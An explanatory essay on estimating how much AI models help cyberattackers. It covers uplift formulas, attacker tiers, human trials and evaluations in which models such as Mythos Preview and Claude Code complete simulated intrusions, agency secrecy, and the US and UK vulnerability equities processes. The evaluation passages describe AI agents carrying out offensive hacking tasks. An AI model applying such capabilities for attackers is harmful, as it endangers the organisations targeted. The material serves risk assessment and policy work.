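# Secret Agency Knowledge and Open Security Expertise in Judging How Much AI Helps Hackers

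## What has to be known to judge AI cyber uplift

Cyber uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with an artificial intelligence (AI) model than without it. AI developers estimate it before they release a model, and governments now do too, because a model that finds software flaws for defenders can find them just as well for attackers. Much of the evidence is public and comes from hacking contests, research papers, reports on past break-ins, and the developers' own tests. Intelligence agencies hold much of the rest. They routinely break into foreign networks and publish very little about how they do it or how often it works.

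### The steps of an intrusion

An intrusion, or break-in to someone else's computers, usually takes several steps. It begins with a weakness, often a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. A stolen password can also serve as the weakness. To use a vulnerability they know about, attackers also need an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability to gain access or control.

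The attacker gets in with an exploit or a password, typically on one machine and with an ordinary user's rights. The attacker then tries to gain privileges, meaning the higher permissions an administrator has, and moves from machine to machine across the network to reach the goal, such as a database to copy, files to lock for ransom or equipment to disrupt.

Practitioners divide this sequence in different ways. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK, lists 15 "tactics", some of which, such as hiding and keeping access, run alongside the others. Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking unit at the US National Security Agency (NSA), counted six stages in a rare public talk, which The Register reported in *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*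 (2026) describes The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in which the attacker has to steal data from a protected internal database. Besides breaking in, the attacker has to steal credentials, move between machines and take unfamiliar software apart to see how it works.

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the maker of the product, so no patch exists. An N-day is publicly known but not yet patched everywhere. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days, partly because a patch shows a careful reader where the flaw was. Joyce made a similar point about states in 2016, saying that operations that run on zero-days were "not that common" and that persistence and focus would be enough against big corporate networks. An agency with its own zero-days has some reason to play them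 down in public, but his account agrees with the paper's, which comes from a very different source.

Joyce instead stressed knowing the target, often better than the people who designed and ran it. This is part of tradecraft, the practical know-how of running an intrusion, such as choosing targets, staying hidden and making exploits reliable. Tradecraft is harder for outsiders to study than vulnerabilities are, because they can look for flaws in the code themselves but can't write up an intrusion that nobody detected.

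### Uplift as a difference

Uplift needs a baseline, which is what an attacker can achieve without the AI model under assessment. Suppose that an attacker tier, a class of attackers with similar skill and resources, has N members. Each makes a attempts a year, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The tier then achieves N × a × p successes a year. Let a′ and p′ stand for the attempts and the chance of success when the same attackers have the model. The added successes are:

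**N × (a′p′ − ap)**

In an invented example, a thousand attackers each make ten attempts a year with a 1% chance of success, which gives 100 successes. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, they get 400, so the uplift is 300 successes a year. Of these, 100 come from the higher chance on the original attempts and 100 from the extra attempts at the old chance. The remaining 100 come from the higher chance on the extra attempts, so they require both changes.

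*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) draws much the same distinction, between "capability uplift" (more skill) and "throughput uplift" (more scale and speed). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) expresses it as two ratios. "Efficacy uplift" is p′ divided by p, and "volume uplift" is the total number of attempts with AI divided by the total without. Its model also lets the number of attackers change and multiplies by the damage each success does. The formula here leaves out damage, so it counts an attack that ruins a corner shop and one that blacks out a city as one success each. This is another reason to apply it to a single tier at a time.

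Ratios are convenient, but they hide the baseline. Over a thousand attempts, doubling a success rate of 0.1% adds one success, while doubling a rate of 20% adds 200. Attackers who already succeed four times in five cannot double their rate, so most of the benefit they get from AI has to come from making more attempts or attacking harder targets. If nobody in the tier attempted a certain kind of attack before, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. The difference can still be calculated, but it depends entirely on a guess about how many people would start. Murray and colleagues face this problem when they consider amateurs attacking a uranium-processing plant.

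The most direct way to measure the difference is an experiment. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one run at the research institute RAND between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave 157 people hacking challenges and gave half of them AI tools. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, which would mean a larger a′ in the formula. Most of these estimates were not statistically significant, and nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI. The study also used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so its results are weak evidence of what a novice could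 do with a model from late 2026.

Researchers can recruit novices for this method, but they cannot recruit a state's best hackers and have half of them attack a foreign ministry without AI, a limit Murray and colleagues point out for the top tier. An agency could conceivably run such a comparison on its own staff in secret.

AI developers refer to uplift in their safety policies without specifying how much they mean. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, compared its members' policies and found thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, with no consensus on what "significant" means. Amazon's threshold at least specifies a baseline, since it counts only help beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide. If attackers can already download a model nearly as good, a new one may add little by this measure, even while AI as a whole adds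 a lot.

### Four inputs

The formula shows what an assessor has to find out. N, a and p describe the attackers' baseline. The size of p depends on the difficulty of the tasks an attacker must complete to reach the goal. How far p′ could rise above p depends on how well the model performs those tasks. The actual values of a′ and p′ depend on who uses the model and what they manage to do with it.

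The baseline is hard to establish, even though it concerns the past. Murray and colleagues wanted success rates for each stage of an attack, by type of attacker and type of defender, but found that such data are rare. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. Victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, and can report only what they detected. The team therefore relied on published statistics, often two or three years old, and on specialists' judgement. When nine cybersecurity experts then estimated the effect of AI on one kind of ransomware attack, they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because probabilities are capped at one, but also because outsiders have no good way to measure the quantities.

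Difficulty matters because, if an attack needs every stage to work, p is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given success at the ones before. Suppose an attack has six stages, and the attacker passes five of them 90% of the time each and the other only 2% of the time. The whole attack succeeds about 1.2% of the time. An AI model that makes one of the easy stages certain raises this to 1.3%, while one that raises the hard stage to 20% raises it to nearly 12%. Rodriguez and colleagues call the hard stage a bottleneck and argue that tests should concentrate there. To find the bottlenecks, they used incident records from Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, and asked experts what each phase of past attacks would have cost.

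The bottlenecks in hacking also change. According to Xiao and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic, writing exploits used to be the step most limited by scarce expertise. They gave the company's model Claude Mythos Preview the patches for 21 Windows flaws, and it built eight complete exploits at an average of about $2,000 each. They acknowledge that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection still take time and resources. As exploits get cheaper, an attacker's chances therefore depend more on tradecraft, which is the part of an attack that outsiders see least.

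A task can also be very hard and hardly matter, because there is a way round it. Suppose that an attacker gets into a certain kind of company with a deceptive email 60% of the time, and with a zero-day 10% of the time. Trying both works 64% of the time, if the two are independent. Now let AI triple the success rate with zero-days. The combined chance goes up to 72%, which is a real gain but nothing like a tripling. Against a target that no email will open, the same improvement would triple the attacker's chances outright. Joyce's remark about zero-days is for this reason more than a curiosity. It bears on which tasks an assessor should be testing in the first place. (The product rule is itself a simplification: real attackers retry, or half-succeed and carry on, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that treating each stage as plain success or failure misses this.)

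Of the four inputs, outsiders can measure the model's performance most directly, if a developer gives them access. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built the simulated company network described above. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* puts the job at about 20 hours for a human. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of the model in 6 of 10, as The Decoder reported. Neither rate is p′. The rate against a well-defended company could be far lower, because the test network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. But an attacker willing to pay for more computing might do better than the test, because the model was still improving when it reached the institute's computing limit.

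Attackers' real use of AI can differ from all of this. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers get the full use of a model's dangerous abilities, and note that effective safeguards would require another factor in the calculation. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI had requests refused. Attackers may also prefer the tools they already have. Rodriguez and colleagues could draw on Google's threat analysts' records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, a kind of evidence that no test produces. Such records cover only the attempts that a company noticed on services it could watch.

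### Who holds the knowledge

Two bodies of knowledge are relevant to the four inputs. Agency holdings are the vulnerabilities, exploits, tradecraft and intelligence that a government agency keeps secret. Open expertise is what people outside the agencies know. Most of it is published, but companies keep some of their data private.

On the secret side, the NSA collects signals intelligence by intercepting communications or entering foreign networks, and it protects classified government systems. USENIX's speaker profile *Rob Joyce* describes Joyce's former NSA unit as the one that supplies tools and expertise for collecting foreign intelligence from computer networks. GCHQ is the NSA's British counterpart, and its National Cyber Security Centre advises companies and the public on defence.

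Civilian government testers fall between the secret agencies and the open security community. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models. Rosen and Covino write in *After Mythos* that CAISI has most of the federal government's technical expertise on the leading models, though they would leave classified threat intelligence to the intelligence community. UK AISI does similar work in Britain and publishes some of its results. AI developers know their own models best and keep records of how customers use them. The open security community is a loose group of academics, security companies, contest players and independent researchers who find vulnerabilities and analyze other people's attacks.

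How to divide this work between intelligence agencies and open security experts became a pressing question in 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days and would not go on general release. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides, with the help of a classified benchmark, which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their cyber abilities. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* that developers can neither see nor contest such a benchmark. An agency might answer that it knows things about attackers that a public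 test would miss or reveal. Who has the better case depends on which of the four inputs is being judged (the baseline, the difficulty of the tasks, the model's performance or its real use) and whether secret knowledge changes the answer for that input.

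## Which attackers AI helps, and who knows what they can already do

The uplift formula applies to one attacker tier at a time, so an assessor must first decide how to divide attackers into tiers. The division also matters for secrecy, because most people who know what a ransomware gang can do don't know what a foreign intelligence service can do.

### Two ways of sorting attackers

The more detailed scheme comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on protecting AI companies from theft. It defines five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each a rough ceiling on the people, time and money behind a single operation. The table follows the definitions as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces them.

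| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
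| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Because the levels describe operations, one attacker can appear at several of them. A leading state can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. OC3 also includes disgruntled employees, who have little money but already have inside access. RAND put them with the criminal gangs because it costs a company about as much to defend against either. That grouping makes sense in a guide for defenders but is less helpful for estimating uplift, since an AI model that writes exploits does little for someone who already has a password.

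Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorts attackers into three tiers. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public material, so their forecasts give outsiders an unusual view of what people with secret knowledge expect. In January 2024, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* set out how much they expected AI to help each tier over the next two years. On their scale, "uplift" is more than "moderate uplift".

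| Stage of attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled criminals, hackers-for-hire, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
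| Moving through the network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The least skilled attackers stood to gain more than the other tiers in researching targets and deceiving people, but nothing in moving through a network. The entry for highly capable states under malware and exploits rests on a guess about how much exploit data they secretly hold. The NCSC thought AI could write malware that evades security filters only if it was trained on good exploit data, and saw a "realistic possibility" that such states had enough. Few organisations are better placed to know, but the NCSC gave the public only that phrase.

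The NCSC dropped the table from its next forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. It now expected AI to matter most in finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, where it had previously expected minimal uplift for the middle tier. It expected only highly capable states to realise AI's full potential in advanced operations. Most other groups would adapt commercial and open models, and skilled criminals would sell AI tools to novices as a service. Although it warned that "technical surprise is likely", the NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027. That judgement looks shaky now that Mythos Preview has completed UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack, although nobody was defending that network.

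### Counting successes, then harm

An invented example shows how much depends on what an assessor counts. Suppose that 1,000 unskilled attackers make ten attempts each, and AI raises their chance of success from 1% to 2%. Twenty state teams also make ten attempts each, and AI raises their chance from 50% to 60%. Nobody makes any extra attempts. The added successes are:

- **Unskilled attackers:** 1,000 × 10 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 100
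- **State teams:** 20 × 10 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 20

The unskilled attackers gain five times as many successes from AI as the states do. But if each unskilled success does $20,000 of harm and each state success does $2 million, AI adds $2 million of harm through the unskilled attackers and $40 million through the states. AI adds more harm through the states whenever a state success does more than five times the harm of an unskilled one. That condition is easily met if the states are after a telephone network and the unskilled attackers are after shop accounts, though any dollar value put on stolen state secrets is somewhat arbitrary.

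Input errors also affect the two estimates differently. If the assessor's count of unskilled attackers is off by a tenth, the uplift estimate for that tier is off by a tenth. For state hackers, uplift is a small difference between two large percentages, so a ten-point mistake about their baseline success rate without AI can mean the true uplift is double the estimate or zero. If their success rate with AI is 60%, a true baseline of 40% would mean 40 added successes, and a true baseline of 60% would mean none.

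### Who knows each baseline

Police, insurers and incident responders, the specialists victims call after a break-in, hold much of the knowledge about what criminals can already do. Police can seize a gang's servers, insurers see claims, and responders see how the intruders got in. They all see successful attacks far better than failed ones, which makes p hard to calculate. Sometimes a gang's own records fill part of the gap. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites research on the internal workings of the Conti ransomware group, including its job openings and the skills it wanted.

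The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and deception as usable even at OC1, because these succeed mainly through the victim's mistakes. An assessor can therefore learn a lot about an amateur's chances by counting such mistakes, without access to secret information.

Threat-intelligence firms have the best public knowledge of middling states because they follow hacking groups across many customers' networks, but they see much less of the top tier. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check this, but if it is true, anyone working from published cases will probably underestimate what the top tier can do without AI, and so overestimate how much AI helps it. Even RAND's 32 interviewees, six of them government security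 specialists, agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels. They disagreed, for example, about whether attackers have zero-days at scale.

Intelligence agencies know about the top tier of attackers from running their own teams and spying on other countries' teams. They can count their own successes and failures, but their knowledge of a rival is limited to what their spying turns up. They also know what an operation costs once the tools exist. RAND warns that outsiders tend to price an attack as if the attacker had to buy or build everything for that attack, when a state can use the same capability many times. An agency could still be badly wrong about its rivals if it assumed they work as it does.

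### Experiments with people

Controlled studies could settle some of this for the lower tiers. UK AISI commissioned the RAND trial of 157 people to study attackers below expert level. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than it improved every later step. Outside a laboratory, more people might attempt attacks as a result. Technical participants who finished a challenge were 1.4 times faster with AI, a smaller gain than the novices'. The differences in speed were not statistically significant. Safeguards slowed the AI group somewhat, since 40% of the people who met refusals had to follow up three times or more.

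EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) reports a smaller experiment on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Half of the 48 participants were novices and half described themselves as experts. Each solved one challenge with AI and one without, so differences in skill between people do not affect the comparison, provided that the two challenges are equally hard. The researchers balanced the challenges for size, complexity and difficulty, and recorded 109 hours of work. With AI, novices' comprehension roughly doubled and matched the experts', while the experts gained little. The AI also gave false and unhelpful answers, some of which harmed the work. Understanding a program is only one step towards exploiting it, so the results are weak evidence of how much AI helps with whole intrusions.

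The third comparison had far more people but a weaker design. Hack The Box, a company that runs online hacking exercises, compared teams in a 72-hour capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, where players break into prepared systems to retrieve hidden strings. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams with human oversight attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The contest did not randomly assign teams to use AI, so the AI teams may have done better because they were more motivated or more skilled.

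In the contest, AI teams' advantage in solve rate was 3.89-fold on medium-difficulty challenges but only 1.69-fold among the top 5% of teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. Yet elite AI teams worked three to four times faster. That speed raises a, the number of attempts, even where p, the success rate, has little room to grow. If the 20 state teams in the invented example could work even twice as fast on real targets, they would gain far more from the extra attempts than from the ten-point rise in their success rate.

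RAND's trial was out of date before it appeared in May 2026. Hardly any participants had solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours and a 2025 chatbot. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the human did little more than deal with processes that had hung.

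On those tasks, both novices and technical users went from almost no chance of success to near certainty. The costs come with a small caveat, because one model built on progress that a different model had already made on the target. A bigger limitation is that the targets were passive. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders who can notice an attack and respond, which will make the tests more expensive and their results dependent on how good the defenders are.

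### Weak defenders and cheap models

Many real organisations are not much better defended than a practice target. Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for firms that have old software and few security staff and are slow to install patches. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

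Murphy and Stone argue that such firms have survived because they far outnumber skilled attackers and most are not profitable to attack. Suppose a break-in is worth $5,000 to a criminal and works one time in ten, for an expected return of $500. If the attempt takes $1,000 worth of a skilled person's time, it loses money on average, so the criminal leaves the firm alone. The attack becomes profitable if AI cuts that cost to $50, even though the firm's defences and the chance of success have not changed. AI also helps attackers develop exploits sooner, which leaves firms that are slow to patch exposed for longer.

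Some researchers expect AI to help defenders more than attackers, but Murphy and Stone reply that this assumes defenders will invest. An AI tool that writes a patch in an hour is of limited use to a company that takes three months to install one. The NCSC made much the same argument in 2025, when it forecast a "digital divide" between systems that keep up and a large proportion that don't. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports on an August 2026 open letter in which more than 100 companies made a related point, asking governments to fund cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. Some of the signatories would presumably profit from this funding by selling the tools.

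Attackers of such firms may not need the best models either. *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports on tests by XBOW, a security company that studies AI hacking. By August, mid-tier models could mostly do moderately complex tasks that models in that tier had struggled with six months earlier. One of them was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without its developer monitoring its use. Stronger models had also improved. OpenAI's GPT-5 had missed 40% of vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.5 missed 10% and did better without a target's source code than GPT-5 had done with it.

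A cheap model can make up for lower skill with repetition. If one run succeeds with probability q and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Ten runs of a model that succeeds 20% of the time have an 89% chance of at least one success, which beats a single run of a model that succeeds 60% of the time. XBOW's head of AI told Johnson that cheaper models now overtake the big ones in this way. The formula overstates their chances, since a model that fails because it lacks a skill will tend to fail again. Each failure on a monitored network is also another chance to get caught, though trailing-edge organisations often don't monitor theirs.

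Cheap models also make the baseline less representative. Murray and colleagues start from attackers who make little or no use of AI, and fewer attackers fit that description every month. Attackers are also becoming harder to sort into tiers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for misuse and concluded that the old ways of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones no longer work as well.

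### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security chiefs of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a joint warning about AI. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says that AI lowers barriers for malicious actors, speeds up attacks and shortens the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. The chiefs expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations within months, not years.

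The agencies gave no evidence for any of this, whether figures, cases or a breakdown by attacker tier. Their advice, which they acknowledged was not new, was to patch faster, replace old systems, limit access and rehearse for incidents. Much of the warning is still plausible on public evidence. RAND's retest, which came out three days later, supports the point about lower barriers better than anything in the statement does. But readers can't tell whether the prediction that models would surpass industry expectations drew on classified tests, intercepted plans or the same public reports everyone else had read. They therefore can't give it much more weight than the signatories' reputations justify. The NCSC's 2024 table was more useful in this respect, because it set out specific expectations that later events could prove wrong.

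### Secret knowledge and the top tier

The human studies suggest that the agencies' knowledge matters most for judging the best state teams, which AI helps least because they already succeed so often. Only the agencies have a good view of what those teams can do. Public evidence is enough to judge how much AI helps amateurs and criminals, who gain the most from it.

The first half of this is sound. The second half depends on reading "adds least" as the smallest rise in the chance of success, and even on that reading nobody has shown it for real state teams. The experts in these studies were contest players and reverse engineers working on practice programs, whereas an OC5 operation has a thousand specialists. The NCSC, which had classified intelligence, expected highly capable states to be the best placed to exploit AI in advanced operations. States may also use AI to run more operations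 or to attack targets that used to be too hard, and neither would raise the success rate on their old targets. Differences in harm per success can also reverse the ranking, so a small uplift for the most capable attackers may matter more than a large one for the least capable. Proving that the top tier's uplift is small would require the agencies' knowledge.

There is also a case against leaving the top tier to the agencies, because some elite skill can be measured. Stanford's *Calling for top cyber talent* offers expert hackers $2,000 for about ten hours of work, so that researchers can study tacit skills such as planning and find out where human performance peaks. A study like this could give the public a baseline for the best individuals, which an AI developer could test against and critics could dispute. It would not capture the infrastructure a state builds over decades, its legal cover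 or its access to communications networks. But AI can't supply most of those either, so the skills of individual hackers may be more important to measure when judging what a model adds.

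## What agencies hold, and how governments decide what stays secret

Besides zero-days, agencies hold finished exploits, tradecraft, knowledge of particular targets and records of past operations. All of these could improve a test of an AI model, though some are much easier to replace with public material than others.

### What each part could add to a test

An undisclosed vulnerability makes a good test item because it cannot have been in the model's training data. A model that appears to find a public flaw may only be reproducing it from that data. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that the company Rival Security traced one of Mythos Preview's celebrated discoveries to a vulnerability already in the model's training data.

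Civilian testers can mostly avoid this problem by using flaws that became public after the model's training ended, or by planting new ones. But they can't easily assemble a set of flaws that state hackers thought worth keeping and that everyone else seems to have missed. A model that found many of those would match top attackers at part of their job. The set might be too small for a precise estimate, though. If a model found 10 out of 50, its true success rate on flaws of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The agency would also have to run the model on its own machines, or risk exposing the flaws to anyone who could read the logs.

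An agency that has built exploits knows what a good one looks like and how much work it took. Former NSA operators told the New York Times in 2019 that analysts had spent almost a year finding the flaw behind EternalBlue, a Windows exploit, and writing the code to use it. Early versions often crashed the target's computer, which could have given the operation away. An evaluator with records like these could check whether a model's exploit is reliable enough to use on someone who might notice, and compare the resources the model used with the time analysts needed. A test that counts one working run as a pass would not distinguish a reliable exploit from one that often crashes the target.

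Some tradecraft is written down. The Hacker News reported that in September 2017 the Shadow Brokers, a group that had been publishing stolen NSA tools for a year, released the manual for UNITEDRAKE, NSA malware that could record a target's keystrokes, webcam and microphone. An agency's experienced operators could use their knowledge to grade a model's whole intrusion, including whether a competent defender would have caught it. These grades would be partly opinion, since two good operators might disagree about whether a move was reckless.

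Knowledge of targets would make tests more realistic. Fortune (2017) reported that another set of leaked documents indicated the NSA had penetrated the Middle Eastern part of SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. An agency that has been inside such a network could build a copy, including its outdated software and alarms. The model's success rate on the copy would be closer to p′, the real chance of success with AI, at least for that target.

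Records of past operations may be the hardest part to replace because they include the failures that an assessor needs to calculate a baseline, at least for the agency's own teams. But few people inside an agency see all of them. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, said in the Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core* that the Shadow Brokers had "operational insight" that most of his fellow operators lacked.

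Any of these holdings could go into the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cyber defence agency run the benchmarking process, with CAISI among the advisers. Outsiders cannot tell whether the benchmark uses any agency holdings.

### From an NSA decision to a White House process

The US government has used vulnerabilities offensively since at least the 1990s, and for years the NSA's director decided which ones to disclose. Healey (2016), in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, explains that keeping flaws secret once caused little conflict because the Soviet Union used its own communications equipment. A flaw in that equipment put no American company at risk. Once everyone used much the same software, an agency that kept a flaw for spying also left its own country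 exposed.

In 2008 President Bush ordered a joint plan for handling such flaws. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued a policy in 2010. The policy created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), the procedure for deciding whether to disclose a newly found vulnerability or keep it for operations. "Equities" are different agencies' interests in fixing the flaw or using it. The process was little used for its first few years. A former White House staffer told Healey that it was "dormant" and that the NSA went on running its own review without formally including other agencies.

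President Obama moved the decisions to the White House in January 2014, but the public heard about the process only that April, because of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software called OpenSSL that many websites relied on. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and used it to gather intelligence. ODNI denied this and, in support, revealed that the government had a review process that favoured disclosure. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, then published nine questions that reviewers asked. They included how widely people used the product, how likely someone else was to find the flaw, and whether the government would know if someone else was exploiting it.

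### The 2017 charter, step by step

The U.S. government published a revised charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, on 15 November 2017. The process covers only vulnerabilities that are newly discovered and not publicly known, so it excludes N-days and badly configured devices, however useful they are to a hacker.

The agency that finds the flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosing or withholding it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, and those with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If one objects, the agencies try to reach agreement before the decision goes to the Equities Review Board.

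The board's members come from the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, plus the CIA, ODNI and the White House budget office. The NSA and the military's Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department, and the FBI through Justice, but nobody on the board represents software companies or the public.

Members weigh four groups of considerations:

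- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how easily an attacker could find and exploit the flaw, how much harm would follow, and whether users would actually install a patch.
- **Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations:** what the government could gain from the flaw, and whether it has another way to get it.
- **Commerce:** the damage to relations with industry if companies learned that the government had known.
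- **International relations:** the same risk with other countries.

The charter has no formula for weighing these against each other. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that anyone could write a reliable one. She told Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from flaws in its own software, because it can't tell how many medical devices and banking machines contain its code.

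If the board can't reach consensus, it votes, and an agency that loses can appeal. When the decision is to disclose a flaw, the agency normally has seven business days to tell the maker. The board can also choose something between disclosure and secrecy, such as warning only certain organisations or limiting how the government may use the flaw. It reconsiders each withheld flaw every year until the government discloses it, or until it becomes public or is fixed some other way. If the government learns in the meantime that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw, board members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

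The biggest gap is that agencies do not have to submit a vulnerability for review if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or got it from a foreign government under a similar arrangement. They only have to report it to the chair and tell the other members how many they have excluded. A seller who wants to sell the same flaw to several customers has a strong incentive to insist on such an agreement. In 2016, before the revised charter, the FBI paid for a tool to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, but did not buy the details of the flaw. According to Healey, officials then decided a review would be pointless because the FBI understood so little about how the tool worked.

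### The published counts

For years the government offered only percentages. In 2015 the NSA said that it had historically disclosed 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The other 9% included flaws that the makers had fixed before the agency told them. A 2016 leak gave counts. Of about 100 vulnerabilities that the White House had reviewed in one year, the government had kept about two secret.

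The government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023, the first year with an official figure, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were vulnerabilities from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The law also requires the office to publish how many of the disclosed flaws have since been patched, but the office said that the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. The office should have published yearly figures going back to 2018, but when Zetter wrote, it had published only those for 2023.

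The number withheld is also missing. If those 29 were 90% of the new vulnerabilities reviewed that year, the government kept about three, and if they were 70%, it kept about 12. The published figure is consistent with both estimates, and neither includes vulnerabilities exempt from review.

### Britain and China

Britain published its own procedure on 29 November 2018, in the National Cyber Security Centre's *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process*. GCHQ also discloses flaws by default. It can keep a flaw secret if there is an overriding intelligence case, or if disclosure might leave the product's users less secure, for example because many of them can't install a fix. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* describes how a technical panel, an equity board and an oversight committee consider cases and review decisions within twelve months.

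The officials who judge these cases in Britain are closer to the intelligence agencies than their American counterparts are. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, complained in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that they seem to come almost entirely from the intelligence community. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, argued that separating the NCSC from GCHQ would make things worse, because the spies would keep looking for flaws and defenders would have less say in what happened to those flaws (Infosecurity Magazine, *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*). Britain does have an outside check that the American process lacks. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees the intelligence agencies' use of surveillance powers, confirmed in its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* that it also oversees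 the Equities Process.

The American and British procedures govern flaws that the government already knows about and may lead it to tell the maker, whereas China requires makers to tell the government. Under regulations in force since September 2021, companies that make network products must report vulnerabilities in them to China's industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. The regulations also restrict researchers from publishing details before a fix is ready or giving them to foreigners other than the maker. The Chinese state therefore learns about many flaws before there is a patch, without having to find or buy them. Such a flaw is less valuable than a true zero-day, since the maker knows about it and is presumably working on a fix. But a state that can write an exploit in days could still use it before most users install the patch.

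### EternalBlue

The best-documented case of a government keeping a software flaw secret is EternalBlue, an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files across a network. The New York Times reported that the NSA held the exploit for more than five years and never seriously considered telling Microsoft about the flaw.

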